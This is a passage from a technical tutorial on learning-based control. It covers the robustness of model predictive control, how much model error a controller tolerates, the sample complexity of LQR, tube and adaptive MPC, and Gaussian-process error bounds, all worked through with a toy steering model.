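The assumption also fails near the boundary of the states from which the car can recover. With |u| ≤ 1, recovery from a start just inside x = 1 takes longer the closer the start is to 1, so no single γ works for the whole interval. If the state is also constrained, recursive feasibility needs a separate argument, because there is no terminal set to guarantee that another feasible step exists.

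### Where the proof needs a perfect model

A suboptimal plan still gives the decrease if its cost is no higher than the shifted plan's, so the solver can start from the shifted plan and stop when time runs out. Whenever the state is in X_f, the plan's cost must also be no higher than that of the terminal controller's plan, or the upper bound fails. Some engineers avoid waiting for a solver by training a network to imitate the planner, but the network then needs a separate stability argument.

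The shape of the set of actions matters little to the theory. Rawlings's lecture on inherent robustness (2025) extends it to a car whose controller chooses an engine speed and one of five gears. But the steering motor that moves only in steps of 0.1 still has no terminal controller, because none of its actions reduces a very small offset.

The assumption of a feasible start is harder to drop. The proof doesn't cover a car that begins outside the set of states from which a feasible plan exists, and it gives no method for bringing the car into that set. It also assumes that the planner has access to the true state, whereas real sensors provide only an estimate.

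The proof depends on the model's accuracy because it starts the shifted plan from x₁ "exactly as predicted". If the plant reaches a different state, the shifted plan may violate a limit or miss X_f. Even if it does neither, its cost can be too high for the proof to hold.

The learned model from the first example, with b = 0.5 where the true value is 1, shows the second problem. Without limits, and again with the stage cost x² + u², the infinite-horizon terminal cost for this model is 13.3x², and the planner applies u = −3.08x. The model predicts a next state of 0.46x, so from x = 1 the cost of the best plan should fall from 13.3 to 2.8. The real next state is −1.08, and the cost rises to 15.4. Every condition of the theorem holds for the model, but the real state grows in magnitude at each step until the car leaves the road.

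A small gust can rule out the shifted plan while still leaving the controller another plan to use. In the two-step run above, the car should arrive at 0.8. If it arrives at 0.81 instead, the next action, −1, leads to 0.62, just outside X_f, where the terminal controller would need slightly more than full steering. The shifted plan is then no longer permitted, but a new plan with actions −1 and −1 is. No gust of up to 0.095 can take this car out of the set where two-step plans exist, because each plan moves it at least that far inside. That margin is incidental, but tube MPC creates one deliberately by planning with room for a bounded error. *Learning-based Homothetic Tube MPC with Non-Asymptotic Guarantees* (Lei, Siriya and colleagues, 2026) applies tube MPC to a learned linear model.

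### Stable loops with no robustness

Some stable MPC loops cannot tolerate even tiny errors. Grimm, Messina and colleagues (2003) gave examples in *Examples of zero robustness in constrained model predictive control*. In these loops, the target is asymptotically stable without disturbances, but arbitrarily small disturbances can keep the state far from it, even though the planning problem remains feasible. They traced this lack of robustness to limits on the state, and to terminal constraints combined with short horizons.

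A contrived plant shows how the terminal constraint can do this. It has two states and an action u between 0 and 1:

x₁⁺ = (1 − u)x₁

x₂⁺ = u|x|, where |x| = √(x₁² + x₂²)

Let the stage cost be |x|² and the horizon two, and require each plan to end at zero. If x₁ is not zero, the plan can meet this requirement only by starting with u = 1. This moves the state to (0, |x|), and u = 0 then moves it to zero. If x₁ is zero, the planner applies u = 0 at the first step. The closed loop therefore reaches zero from any state in at most two steps.

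Now suppose a disturbance adds 0.001 to x₁ after every step. At (0.001, 1), the planner has to apply u = 1, which sets x₁ to 0 and slightly increases x₂. The disturbance then returns x₁ to 0.001, and the planner has to apply u = 1 again. The distance from the target never falls below 1, and a disturbance of one billionth would have the same effect.

The plant itself is easy to control. Holding u at 0.5 shrinks the distance by at least 29% per step, with or without small disturbances. Increasing the horizon to three also fixes the loop, because the controller can first apply an action near zero, which takes the state from (0.001, 1) to a distance of about 0.001. With a horizon of two, the optimal cost is |x|² on the line x₁ = 0 but about 2|x|² right next to it, and an arbitrarily small disturbance moves the state across that jump.

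Grimm and colleagues found that a loop without any robustness must have an optimal cost and a feedback law that are discontinuous somewhere inside the feasible region. A complete lack of robustness is therefore impossible for linear plants with convex constraint sets, meaning sets that contain the straight line between any two of their points. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (2011) applies the same reasoning to a linear model with a learned correction. It keeps the relevant constraints linear, so the optimal cost stays continuous even when the correction is nonlinear.

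Driving doesn't fit the convex case. A road with a parked van in the middle is not a convex set, because the straight line between a position on the van's left and one on its right passes through the van. The best action switches from passing on the left to passing on the right at some lateral offset, and near that offset measurement noise could change the choice each time the planner replans. The simplest robustness guarantee no longer applies, although such a planner may still be robust.

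A control loop can be robust even if its feedback law is discontinuous. Rawlings gives the plant x₁⁺ = x₁ + u, x₂⁺ = x₂ + u³, which no continuous feedback can stabilise. When both states are positive the action must be negative, and when both are negative it must be positive. A continuous law would therefore equal zero somewhere in between, and the state would stay there. Rawlings credits Grimm, Tuna and colleagues (2005), in *Model predictive control*, with proving that MPC is robust for this plant with a terminal cost, no terminal set and a horizon of at least four.

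His lecture on robustness gives a more general argument that doesn't need the optimal cost to be continuous. It considers the cost of one fixed plan, the shifted one, which does vary continuously with the starting state. If the terminal set has the form V_f ≤ c, the terminal controller ends the shifted plan strictly inside it, which leaves room for a small error. The contrived plant had no such room, since its terminal set was a single point. A hard limit along the way can remove it too, because a plan that just touches an obstacle may hit it after the slightest push. Where the shifted plan does stay permitted,

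V_N(x⁺) ≤ V_N(x) − α₁(|x|) + σ(|d|),

where d collects the disturbance and the measurement errors, and σ is zero at zero and increasing. This is the Lyapunov condition for input-to-state stability, and it holds for all errors below some δ > 0.

The argument shows that δ exists but not how large it is. Knowing δ would still not be enough. With the model b = 0.5, the offset grows by 7.5% at every step even near the centre, where the model's error is below any δ. Engineers need a bound on the error relative to the size of the state.

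## How much model error a stable controller tolerates

Suppose better data on the toy car x⁺ = 2x + bu show that b lies between 0.5 and 1, but not where. With the action u = −kx, the loop is x⁺ = (2 − bk)x, which is asymptotically stable exactly when bk is between 1 and 3. For b = 0.5 this requires k > 2, and for b = 1 it requires k < 3, so any k between 2 and 3 works for every b in the interval. With k = 2.5, each step multiplies the offset by a factor between −0.5 and 0.75. The controller k = 4, which looked ideal for the point estimate b = 0.5, fails once b reaches 0.75.

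The engineers could not have made this repair from the original recordings, which gave an estimate of 0.5 with a standard error of 0.5. The usual 95% interval ran from about −0.5 to 1.5, and no k works if the same steering command might move the car either way. To narrow the interval to a width of 0.5, the engineers need either 16 times as many recordings or steering movements four times as large, and the larger movements are usually much easier to arrange.

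For a plant x⁺ = ax + bu with a > 1, a single feedback gain can stabilize the plant for every b between two positive limits exactly when the upper limit divided by the lower is less than (a + 1)/(a − 1). This bound falls from 21 at a = 1.1 to 3 at a = 2 and 1.22 at a = 10, so a more unstable plant needs a more accurate model.

### Errors that shrink with the state

With several state variables, the coefficients become matrices A and B, and the engineers have estimates Â and B̂. Schoellig and colleagues rewrite the true plant as the model plus one combined disturbance:

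x⁺ = Âx + B̂u + w̃, where w̃ = (A − Â)x + (B − B̂)u + w.

The only part of w̃ that comes from outside the system is w. The rest depends on the state and the action, so a higher gain, which produces larger actions, also produces larger errors.

How much one can prove about stability depends on the form of the error bound. Take the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + e, where e is the model error. If the only known bound is |e| ≤ 0.1, one can prove only practical stability, with a final offset of at most 0.2. If instead |e| ≤ 0.1|x|, then |x⁺| ≤ 0.6|x| and the state converges to zero. The loop tolerates any proportional error bound below 0.5|x|.

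Real models often require a combination of the two bounds. If |e| ≤ c|x| + d and c is below 0.5, the final offset is at most d/(0.5 − c). For c = 0.1 and d = 0.05, this limit is 0.125.

A linear model of a linear plant automatically has a proportional error bound because its error vanishes when x and u are both zero. But this relies on knowing the equilibrium. If a car's steering is slightly off-centre, so that the car needs a small constant command to go straight, the error at the target is no longer zero and d > 0. Gaussian-process and Koopman models, which describe nonlinear plants, can also have this offset.

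### Robust control from a finite amount of data

Dean, Mania and colleagues (2017) worked out how much data is enough for a linear plant in *On the Sample Complexity of the Linear Quadratic Regulator*. The *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) is the controller that minimises the long-run average of a quadratic cost, such as x² + u². In their procedure, engineers run the plant N times from zero, applying random actions for T steps each time, and fit A and B by least squares. They then bound the errors in A and B by ε_A and ε_B, and search for a controller that stabilises every model within those bounds.

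Their first result concerns the fit. It assumes independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ_w and Gaussian actions with standard deviation σ_u. With n state variables, p actions and N ≥ 8(n + p) + 16 log(4/δ) runs, the error in B satisfies

‖B̂ − B‖ ≤ 16(σ_w/σ_u)√((n + 2p) log(36/δ)/N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. A similar bound holds at the same time for A. It is tighter if the actions and noise move the state strongly in every direction.

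For one state and one action at 95% confidence, this bound is about 35 times the usual two standard errors. This may be partly because the proof uses only the last step of each run, but Dean and colleagues also concede that such analyses rarely produce realistic constants. They therefore also offer a bootstrap, which simulates new data from the fitted model, refits the model many times and takes a high percentile of the resulting errors. In their experiment, the bootstrap bounds were around twice the true errors. This makes the bootstrap much more useful for design, although they still recommend the proven bound for critical systems.

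The next step is to test whether a controller can withstand the error. Suppose the engineers use the midpoint b̂ = 0.75 and k = 2.5. The model's loop is x⁺ = 0.125x, and the error is at most 0.25 × 2.5|x| = 0.625|x|. A loop with factor 0.125 amplifies a sustained disturbance by at most 1/(1 − 0.125) = 1.14. The product, 0.625 × 1.14 = 0.71, is less than 1, so the real loop is stable. Dean and colleagues prove the same test for matrices:

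‖(Δ_A + Δ_B K)(zI − Â − B̂K)⁻¹‖ < 1.

Here K is the matrix of gains in u = Kx, Δ_A and Δ_B are the model errors, and the norm is the largest amplification over all frequencies. For k = 4 with b̂ = 0.5, the product is 2, so the test correctly gives no guarantee. The test can also reject controllers that work, because it allows for errors of either sign.

The main theorem bounds how much this caution can raise the control cost. Let K* be the optimal controller for the true plant, M the largest amplification in its loop, and ζ = (ε_A + ε_B‖K*‖)M. If ζ ≤ 1/5, the robust design finds a stabilising controller whose cost exceeds the optimum by a fraction of at most 5ζ. For the toy plant with b = 1 and the coefficient 2 known, K* = −1.62 and M = 1.62, so the theorem applies if ε_B is at most 0.076. Searching over k directly would succeed for any ε_B below 1/3, so the theorem requires a model about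 four times as accurate as necessary.

Combining the two results gives a relative excess cost that shrinks as 1/√N, provided N is large enough. Dean and colleagues point out that, in this formula, heavily damped plants are easier to control than unstable ones but harder to estimate, because the actions barely move a heavily damped plant.

### When the point estimate is good enough

Robust design trades some performance for its guarantee. *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Mania, Tu and Recht, 2019) analyzes the simpler method of designing the optimal controller as if the estimate were exact. If the errors in A and B are at most ε, the extra cost is at most Cε², where C depends on the plant. The extra cost therefore falls as 1/N when the errors fall as 1/√N.

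In the toy plant with b = 1 and the cost x² + u², estimating b as 0.9 raises the cost by 3.4%, and estimating it as 0.95 raises it by only 0.8%, so halving the error removes about three quarters of the extra cost. An estimate of 0.8 adds 16%, an estimate of 0.55 makes the cost six times the optimum, and estimates below about 0.513 make the loop unstable.

The theorem applies only if ε is small enough, and Mania and colleagues stress that it must be much smaller than for the robust design. For the toy plant, their first theorem guarantees stability only if the error in b is below about 0.000006, a limit some twelve thousand times stricter than the robust theorem's. They chose crude constants to keep the algebra short, and the actual controller keeps the plant stable with an error of 0.48, but an engineer who doesn't know b can't rely on that larger margin.

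Dean and colleagues simulated a plant with three weakly coupled states, each growing by about 1% per step, and an objective that penalised actions a thousand times more than states. After 60 runs of six steps each, the point-estimate controller stabilised the plant in only about 80 of 100 repetitions.

An example with a single state and the same costs helps explain this. Suppose the true growth factor is 1.01, but noisy data suggest 0.95. Under this model the state decays by itself, so the optimal action is only −0.009x. With that action the true factor is 1.001, so the state slowly diverges, and the design software gives no warning. The robust method, by contrast, reports when the uncertainty is too large for it to find a controller. When the point-estimate controller did stabilise the plant, it often had the lower cost, so a sensible compromise is to design with the point estimate and then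 apply the robustness test.

### Plants that need exponentially more data

In the bounds so far, the number of runs grows only in proportion to n + p, but the bounds also contain constants of the plant, such as M, that can grow enormously. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022) proved in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard* that this is sometimes unavoidable, whatever the algorithm and experiments.

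The difficulty comes from actions that reach a state only through a chain of other states. In a simple car model, the command changes the wheel angle, the wheel angle changes the heading, and the heading changes the offset. The *controllability index* κ is the number of steps before the actions can influence every state, here three. Let μ < 1 be the minimum strength that the class of plants guarantees for each link in such a chain. With unit noise, average action energy σ_u² and a permitted failure probability δ below 1/2, any method that works for the whole class needs

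Nσ_u² ≥ ½(1/μ)^(2κ−2) ((1 − μ)/μ)² log(1/(3δ)).

For μ = 0.5, σ_u = 1 and δ = 0.05, the minimum is 4 samples for κ = 2, about 250,000 for κ = 10 and 260 billion for κ = 20.

The proof uses two plants that differ only in the sign of one link. A gain that stabilises one plant destabilises the other, so the learner must determine the sign. The same problem arises when an interval for b includes zero. Here the sign is hard to determine because actions reach that link only after passing through all the earlier ones. With ten states and μ = 0.5, only 0.2% of each action remains by then. *Linear Systems can be Hard to Learn* (2021) had already shown that fitting some linear plants takes exponentially many samples.

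In this example, noise disturbs only one of the states, and Tsiamis and colleagues left open whether noise in every state would make the problem easy. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, answered that it would not. Their two plants differ by an amount m in a single entry of B, and noise excites every state. If r > 1 is the growth factor of the unstable mode and v < (r − 1)/2 the strength of each link, no single gain can stabilise both plants once

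m ≥ (2v/(r − 1))ⁿ.

When r = 2, as in the toy plant, and v = 0.25, the tolerable difference halves with every added state. With ten states it is below 0.001, whereas k = 2.5 in the toy plant tolerates a difference of 0.5. The engineers may estimate B quite accurately and still not know which of two incompatible controllers to use. In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, only one number in B was unknown and least squares could estimate it easily, but the amount of data needed for a 90% success rate still grew exponentially with the number of states.

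These are worst cases, and a car's steering chain is short. Tsiamis and colleagues also proved an upper bound that grows exponentially with κ, but not with n when κ is fixed, so a plant with many states and short chains remains manageable. The worst cases are a greater concern for long chains of connected parts, where the last part responds only faintly to the first.

### Tube MPC

The LQR results ignore limits on steering and position. Tube MPC handles them by planning an ideal path z with actions v, as if the model were exact, and applying

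u = v − k(x − z)

to the real car. Take the toy plant with b = 1, gusts of up to 0.05, |u| ≤ 1 and k = 1.5. Like the tracking error earlier, the deviation x − z stays within 0.1 if it starts there, so the real car travels inside a tube of that half-width around the planned path.

The planner keeps z that far inside the lane edges and also reserves 1.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 of the steering for corrections, so |v| ≤ 0.85. The planned path can then start at any offset below 0.85, and the real car can start up to 0.1 further out. This covers the whole range of 0.95 from which any controller could recover under these gusts. The recursive feasibility proof from the previous section still works because it now applies only to the planned path, which follows the model exactly.

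Model error can be treated in the same way. If b is between 0.5 and 1 and the planner uses 0.75, the error (b − 0.75)u is at most 0.25 in magnitude because |u| ≤ 1. With k = 8/3, the model predicts that each deviation disappears in one step, so the tube's half-width is 0.25. The proof therefore guarantees only that the car ends up within 0.25 of the centre. But once the planned path has reached the centre, the real offset shrinks by at least a third per step and converges to zero. The proof doesn't show this because it uses the same error bound for every action, although smaller actions cause smaller errors.

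A *homothetic* tube keeps its shape but can change size along the path. In this example, without gusts, its half-width α changes from one predicted step to the next according to

α⁺ = 0.25(|v| + (8/3)α).

Once the planned actions are zero, the half-width shrinks from 0.25 to 0.17, 0.11 and so on. When the system has several states, the planner chooses the centre and size of each cross-section together with the actions.

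Earlier adaptive tube MPC methods typically required engineers to already have a set of models containing the true plant. Lei and colleagues construct that set from data. They first collect recordings with a bounded exploratory controller, then fit the model by regularised least squares, which penalises large coefficients, and put a box around the estimate. A finite-sample error bound, which falls roughly as 1/√k after k samples, sets the size of the box. While the controller runs, the software keeps updating the estimate and intersects each new box with the previous ones. The set of possible models therefore never grows, so a plan that was safe for the old set is also safe for the new one.

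The controller also adds a small random signal to every action, because a car that only drives straight provides little information about its steering. The theorem requires bounded, independent disturbances, enough initial data, a feasible first plan, a terminal set, and a single gain K and a single quadratic Lyapunov function that work for every model in the first box. With probability at least 1 − δ, the planner then stays feasible and within its limits. Also with probability at least 1 − δ, the state satisfies |x_k| ≤ β(k) + c, where β(k) decays to zero and c remains because the disturbances never stop.

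The requirement of a common gain is the matrix form of the condition 2 < k < 3. It can't be met if the first box is too wide, and for the pairs of plants that Zeng and colleagues constructed, the box would have to be extremely small. The formula for the size of the box also includes the norm of the true coefficients, which is unknown, so engineers still need an upper limit on that norm from some other source. The only demonstration is a simulation of an unstable plant with two states, in which the controller stayed within all its limits. This is encouraging, but it gives little indication of how large the boxes and tubes become for a real vehicle.

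### Learning during operation

Lei and colleagues' controller learns while it runs, an approach control engineers have pursued since the 1950s as *adaptive control*. In the toy plant, such a controller can correct a wrong estimate after one step. If the car starts at x = 1 with the wrong estimate b̂ = 0.5 and the controller uses k = 2/b̂, the first action is −4 and the car lands at −2 instead of 0. The controller can then calculate b = (−2 − 2)/(−4) = 1. Its next action is 4, which brings the car to the centre.

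Around 1980, several groups, including Goodwin, Ramadge and Caines for discrete time, proved that adaptive controllers of this general kind are stable. The theorems covered linear plants with unknown constant coefficients and no disturbances. The engineer had to know the delay between action and response, an upper limit on the number of states, and usually the sign of the action's effect. The plant also could not have hidden unstable motion while its output was on target. Under these conditions, all signals stay bounded and the tracking error converges to zero, even if the estimated coefficients never converge to the true ones.

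A small continuous-time case shows the method of proof. Let dx/dt = ax + u with a unknown, let u = −k̂x, and raise the gain according to dk̂/dt = x². The function

V = ½x² + ½(k̂ − a − 1)²

then satisfies dV/dt = −x². V includes the distance between the gain and a value that would work, so it can fall even while the state is still growing. The engineer doesn't need to know a, since a appears only in the proof.

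Under a constant disturbance, the state never quite reaches zero, so x² stays positive and k̂ grows without limit, roughly as the cube root of time. A high gain is harmless on this idealised plant, but it eventually causes harm on a real one because motors and sensors have lags that the model leaves out.

Omitting a delay from a model can be worse than getting a coefficient wrong. Suppose each steering command in the toy plant takes effect one step late, so that x⁺ depends on the previous action. The gain k = 2.5 worked for every b between 0.5 and 1 without the delay, but with the delay and b = 1, the state goes from 1 to 2, 1.5, −2 and then −7.75. No controller of the form u = −kx can stabilise the delayed plant, however precisely b is known. The plant's two characteristic factors always add up to 2, so at least one of them has a magnitude of 1 or more.

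Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985) gave the best-known counterexample of this type in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*. The adaptive controller was designed for the plant 2/(s + 1), but the real plant had an additional factor 229/(s² + 30s + 229), a fast and well-damped lag. The task required a feedback gain of about 1. By Routh's test, the loop with the real plant is stable at any fixed gain from there up to about 17, so a fixed-gain controller would have had a comfortable margin. But in their simulations, sinusoidal commands or disturbances made the adaptive gain drift upwards until the loop became unstable.

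One test frequency was 16.1 radians per second, where the real plant's response lags the action by exactly half a cycle. The assumed plant never lags by more than a quarter of a cycle, so the adaptation rule relies on a wrong assumption about the effect of the actions. The theorems placed no restriction on the command's frequency, so the test is relevant even if this frequency was chosen to cause trouble. A persistent disturbance can also cause drift at other frequencies.

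Flight testing had already shown the danger of a gain that stays too high. On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane broke up over California, killing its pilot, Michael Adams. Its MH-96 flight control system raised its gains until it detected a small oscillation, then lowered them. The official investigation traced the start of the accident to an electrical disturbance that degraded the controls and to Adams, who was probably distracted and misreading an instrument and let the aircraft drift far off its heading, rather than to adaptation. The plane entered a spin at about Mach 5 and recovered, but the adaptive system then went into a sustained pitch oscillation and failed to lower its gain as the air became denser. The resulting loads destroyed the aircraft. The MH-96 predated the stability theorems, so the crash doesn't contradict them, but the failure involved limits that simple linear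 models leave out, such as how fast the control surfaces can move.

Researchers responded in the 1980s by modifying the adaptation rules. With a *dead zone*, the controller updates its estimate only when the error exceeds the expected noise. Suppose the toy car is at x = 0.01 with the correct estimate b̂ = 1, and a gust of 0.015 arrives. The controller attributes the gust's effect to its own action of −0.02 and lowers b̂ to 0.25, which raises k to 8. The next step then takes the car from 0.015 to −0.09. With a dead zone wide enough to cover the gust, b̂ would have stayed at 1. *Projection*, which keeps estimates within known limits, would have kept b̂ from falling below 0.5, and the car would have moved only to −0.03.

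*Leakage*, which Ioannou and Kokotović developed, continually pulls the gain back down. In the continuous example, the rule becomes dk̂/dt = x² − σk̂ with a small σ > 0. A constant push can then no longer drive the gain to infinity, but the state no longer converges exactly to the target. For a = 1 and σ = 0.01, the gain decays until the state starts to grow again, and x settles at a distance of 0.1 from the target even without any disturbance. The engineer gives up asymptotic stability on an ideal plant to get practical stability on a more realistic one. Proofs for such rules tolerate unmodelled lags only if the lags are small in a suitable sense, and someone has to show separately that they are.

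Lei and colleagues' shrinking boxes serve much the same purpose as projection, and their random signal keeps the data informative. But they prove their theorem only for a plant that is exactly linear and whose measured state includes everything its next movement depends on. If that state omits a steering delay, no model in the box describes the car, however much data the controller collects.

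## Nonlinear models learned from data, and their error bounds

Lei and colleagues' boxes contain only linear models, but tyres lose grip as they slide, and a crowned road pushes a car outwards by an amount that depends on its position. Suppose the toy plant is

x⁺ = 2x + u + g(x),

where g is the road's unknown push and g(0) = 0 at the crown. Measuring g at a hundred offsets doesn't bound it anywhere else, because it could have a spike between any two of them. A valid error bound for a nonlinear model therefore needs an assumption as well as data, usually about how quickly the plant's behaviour can change between measured points.

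### Gaussian processes

A *Gaussian process* (GP) is a regression method that returns a prediction μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x) for every input. The engineer chooses a *kernel* k(x, x′), which expresses how closely the function's values at x and x′ go together. A popular choice is the squared exponential, exp(−(x − x′)²/(2ℓ²)), where the length scale ℓ determines how far a measurement's influence reaches. After measurements y with noise variance λ,

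μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ²(x) = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

Here k(x) lists the kernel values between x and the measured inputs, and K contains those between all pairs of measured inputs. The uncertainty is small near the data and large far from it. It depends on the measured inputs but not the measured outputs, so unexpected outputs don't widen it unless the engineer changes the kernel.

A stability proof needs a factor β such that |g(x) − μ(x)| ≤ βσ(x) holds at every x simultaneously. To get one, the engineer has to limit how complicated g can be. Each kernel has its own space of functions, the *reproducing kernel Hilbert space* (RKHS), which consists of sums g(x) = Σαᵢk(xᵢ, x) and their limits. The size of such a sum is its norm,

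‖g‖² = ΣΣαᵢαⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ).

For the squared exponential kernel, a single bump of height a has norm |a|. A function that wiggles much faster than ℓ needs large bumps that nearly cancel, so its norm is far larger. If ‖g‖ is at most B, and the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation R, the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for

β = B + (R/√λ)√(ln det(I + K/λ) + 2 ln(1/δ)).

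Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, took this formula from a little-used result in a 2012 doctoral thesis. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (2016) points out that such bounds don't require g to be random. They hold even if an adversary chooses g, provided the norm of g stays within B.

Without noise, β equals B. For the crowned road with ℓ = 2 and B = 0.5, the single exact measurement g(0) = 0 gives μ = 0 and σ(x) = √(1 − exp(−x²/4)), which is at most |x|/2. So |g(x)| ≤ 0.25|x|, a proportional bound of the kind that proves convergence. If a second exact measurement gives g(0.8) = 0, the bound at x = 0.9 drops from 0.21 to 0.008. Most of that precision comes from the kernel and B, which allow almost no change in g over such a short distance.

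Measurement noise removes the proportionality. If each measurement has a noise standard deviation of 0.1, σ(0) is 0.1 after one measurement at the crown and still 0.01 after a hundred. The bound at the target stays above zero, so it proves only practical stability. For plants with a known equilibrium, Schoellig and colleagues mention the remedy of modifying the GP to predict that equilibrium exactly.

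### When the kernel doesn't fit

In an example by Schoellig and colleagues, a simulated car learns the height of its terrain, h(p) = 0.01 cos(18p), from noisy measurements that don't cover one stretch of road. A model built from the right periodic functions predicts the terrain in the gap correctly. A GP with kernel parameters tuned to the data gives appropriately wide uncertainty bands there. With the wrong kernel parameters, the GP's predictions are biased and its bands are too narrow.

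A modest mismatch in the kernel's length scale ℓ can make the theorem inapplicable. The function exp(−x²/2) has norm 1 for a squared exponential kernel with ℓ = 1, and 1.9 with ℓ = 1.4. The norm is infinite from ℓ = √2 upwards, so at ℓ = 1.5 no value of B satisfies the assumption. A pure cosine such as the terrain isn't in this kernel's space for any ℓ, although functions in the space can approximate it arbitrarily closely on a given stretch of road. Fiedler and colleagues warn about mismatched kernel parameters and add that software often retunes these parameters during operation, which the standard theorems don't cover.

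Another difficulty in the terrain example is that the car's acceleration depends on the slope, while the GP's bands are for the height. If lengths are in metres, the hills are only a centimetre high, but their slope reaches 18% and changes the car's acceleration by up to 1.7 m/s². A model that is wrong about the height by less than a centimetre could miss this change in acceleration entirely.

### Growing a certified region

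*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) combined GP bounds with Lyapunov's method. The algorithm starts with a rough physical model, a GP for the model's errors, a Lyapunov function V and a controller that already stabilizes a small region. It then repeatedly certifies a region, takes a measurement inside it and updates the model.

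To certify a state, they compute the largest value that V could have after the next step:

V(μ(x, u)) + L_V βσ(x, u).

Here μ predicts the whole next state, and L_V is a *Lipschitz constant* of V, so the values of V at two states differ by at most L_V times the distance between them. If the worst-case value of V at the next state is below V(x) for every state with V(x) ≤ c, then with high probability those states belong to the region of attraction.

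For the crowned road, let V = |x| and u = −1.5x, with steering limited to |u| ≤ 1. If |g(x)| ≤ 0.25|x|, the size of the next offset is at most 0.75|x| while the steering is below its limit. When the steering is at its limit, the next offset is at most 2|x| − 1 + 0.25|x|, which is less than |x| only if |x| < 0.8. The certified region is therefore the interval from −0.8 to 0.8.

No computer can check infinitely many states, so Berkenkamp and colleagues check a grid. If every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, it is enough for V to fall at each grid point by more than τ times

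L_V L_f(L_π + 1) + L_V,

where L_f and L_π are Lipschitz constants of the plant and the controller. In the example this factor is 6.6. With τ = 0.001, V has to fall by at least 0.0066, and no grid point closer to the target than about 0.026 can pass. The initial controller, which someone has already shown to be stable near the target, has to cover that gap.

Keeping the same τ requires 1,000 grid points for one state variable between −1 and 1, four million for two and 256 trillion for four. Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge this growth and suggest refining the grid only where the test requires it. They also note that the check needn't run in real time, because the car can keep using an older certified controller.

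The next measurement must also be safe. From x = 0.5, the worst-case push is 0.125, so any action between −1 and −0.325 keeps the next offset within ±0.8. The action −0.2 could move the offset to 0.925, so the car may not try it yet. Among the permitted state-action pairs, the method picks the one with the widest confidence interval. In the example, exact measurements showing no push at 0.8 and −0.8 extend the certified region to at least ±0.97.

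With noisy measurements and a known B, the theorem guarantees with probability at least 1 − δ that the certified region stays within the true one. After finitely many measurements, the certified region also includes everything that an ideal explorer with slightly imperfect knowledge could certify. This second guarantee is for an idealised algorithm, and only the safety argument carries over to the practical version.

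The experiment used a simulated inverted pendulum whose motor was too weak to recover from large angles. The initial physical model had too low a mass and no friction. The pendulum never fell during learning, and after 50 measurements the certified region of a neural network controller had grown well beyond the initial one and still lay inside the true region of attraction.

However, the theoretical β was too conservative for efficient learning, so Berkenkamp and colleagues fixed it at 2. They point out that this makes V very likely to decrease at each state considered separately, but not at every state simultaneously. Fiedler and colleagues later tested this factor on 100 random functions, with 10,000 datasets for each. On average, the function left the GP's band at one or more points in 27% of the datasets. The results varied so much that the band must have failed nearly always for some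 functions and almost never for others. The test was fairly severe because the data covered only a quarter of the interval on which the band had to hold, but a machine that explores also needs a bound that holds beyond its data.

### Leaving safety to a simpler model

In *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control*, discussed earlier, Aswani and colleagues make a safety argument that does not depend on the learned model. Their planner predicts the outcome of each sequence of actions with two models. The prediction from a simple linear model with a known error bound must stay within the limits by the margins of a tube. The planner uses the learned model's prediction only to compute the cost by which it ranks the sequences.

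For the crowned road, suppose we know from physics alone that |g(x)| ≤ 0.05. The linear model is then x⁺ = 2x + u, and the tube from the previous section keeps the car within its limits. The proof of recursive feasibility does not use the learned model, so it holds however inaccurate that model is.

Convergence isn't guaranteed in the same way. With the learned model b = 0.5, the offset still grows near the centre, as it did under ordinary MPC, until the linear model's limits force a different action. The car stays on the road but may weave across it indefinitely.

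In this design, learning can't enlarge the safe region. If the guaranteed bound on g were 0.5, no controller could guarantee recovery from offsets beyond 0.5, and even a perfect learned model wouldn't change the tube's limits. In Berkenkamp and colleagues' method, the safe region grows with the data, but a wrong B or kernel can then cause a crash. For a car, keeping the safety proof separate from the learned model seems the better default wherever physics gives a tolerable bound, because engineers can replace the model without repeating the proof.

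### From one step to a whole plan

A GP bound on the next state doesn't directly bound a plan of fifty steps. After one step, the true state lies somewhere in a set around the prediction, and the next prediction has to cover every state in that set. If the plant multiplies distances by at most L and each step adds an error of at most ε, then

eₖ₊₁ ≤ Leₖ + ε.

For the plant x⁺ = 2x + u with a fixed sequence of actions, the Lipschitz constant L is 2, so a one-step model error of up to ε = 0.01 can grow to 10.23 after ten steps. With the feedback u = −1.5x + v, L is 0.5 and the error never exceeds 0.02. A planner that ignores its future feedback corrections will therefore classify almost every long plan as unsafe.

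Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2019), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, construct confidence regions for whole predicted trajectories and add a terminal set to ensure recursive feasibility. They tested the method on an inverted pendulum and a cart with a pole. Their theorem requires valid one-step bounds, but Fiedler and colleagues list this work among the implementations that used a heuristic β instead.

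Most GP-based MPC reduces computation by carrying forward only a mean and a covariance. According to Schoellig and colleagues, common versions linearise the model around the predicted mean or match the first two moments of the distribution. Some also ignore the correlation between the model's errors at successive steps. Each of these shortcuts makes the stated probability of staying within the limits an estimate.

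The correlation matters because the unknown function is the same at every step. Suppose the model error e in x⁺ = 0.5x + e is an unknown constant with standard deviation 0.01. The state settles at 2e, which has a standard deviation of 0.02. A planner that treats the errors as independent at each step calculates 0.0115, which is more than 40% too low.

Linearisation can miss a failure altogether. In one example, the car's offset x follows x⁺ = 2x + u with u = −1.5x and |u| ≤ 1, and its starting value has mean 0.95 and standard deviation 0.05. The mean starts inside the region of attraction, so its trajectory converges to zero. The linearised standard deviation rises to 0.4 and then halves at every step, so after ten steps the predicted position is within a centimetre or so of the centre (if x is in metres). But the car has a 16% chance of starting beyond 1, and from there it leaves the road.

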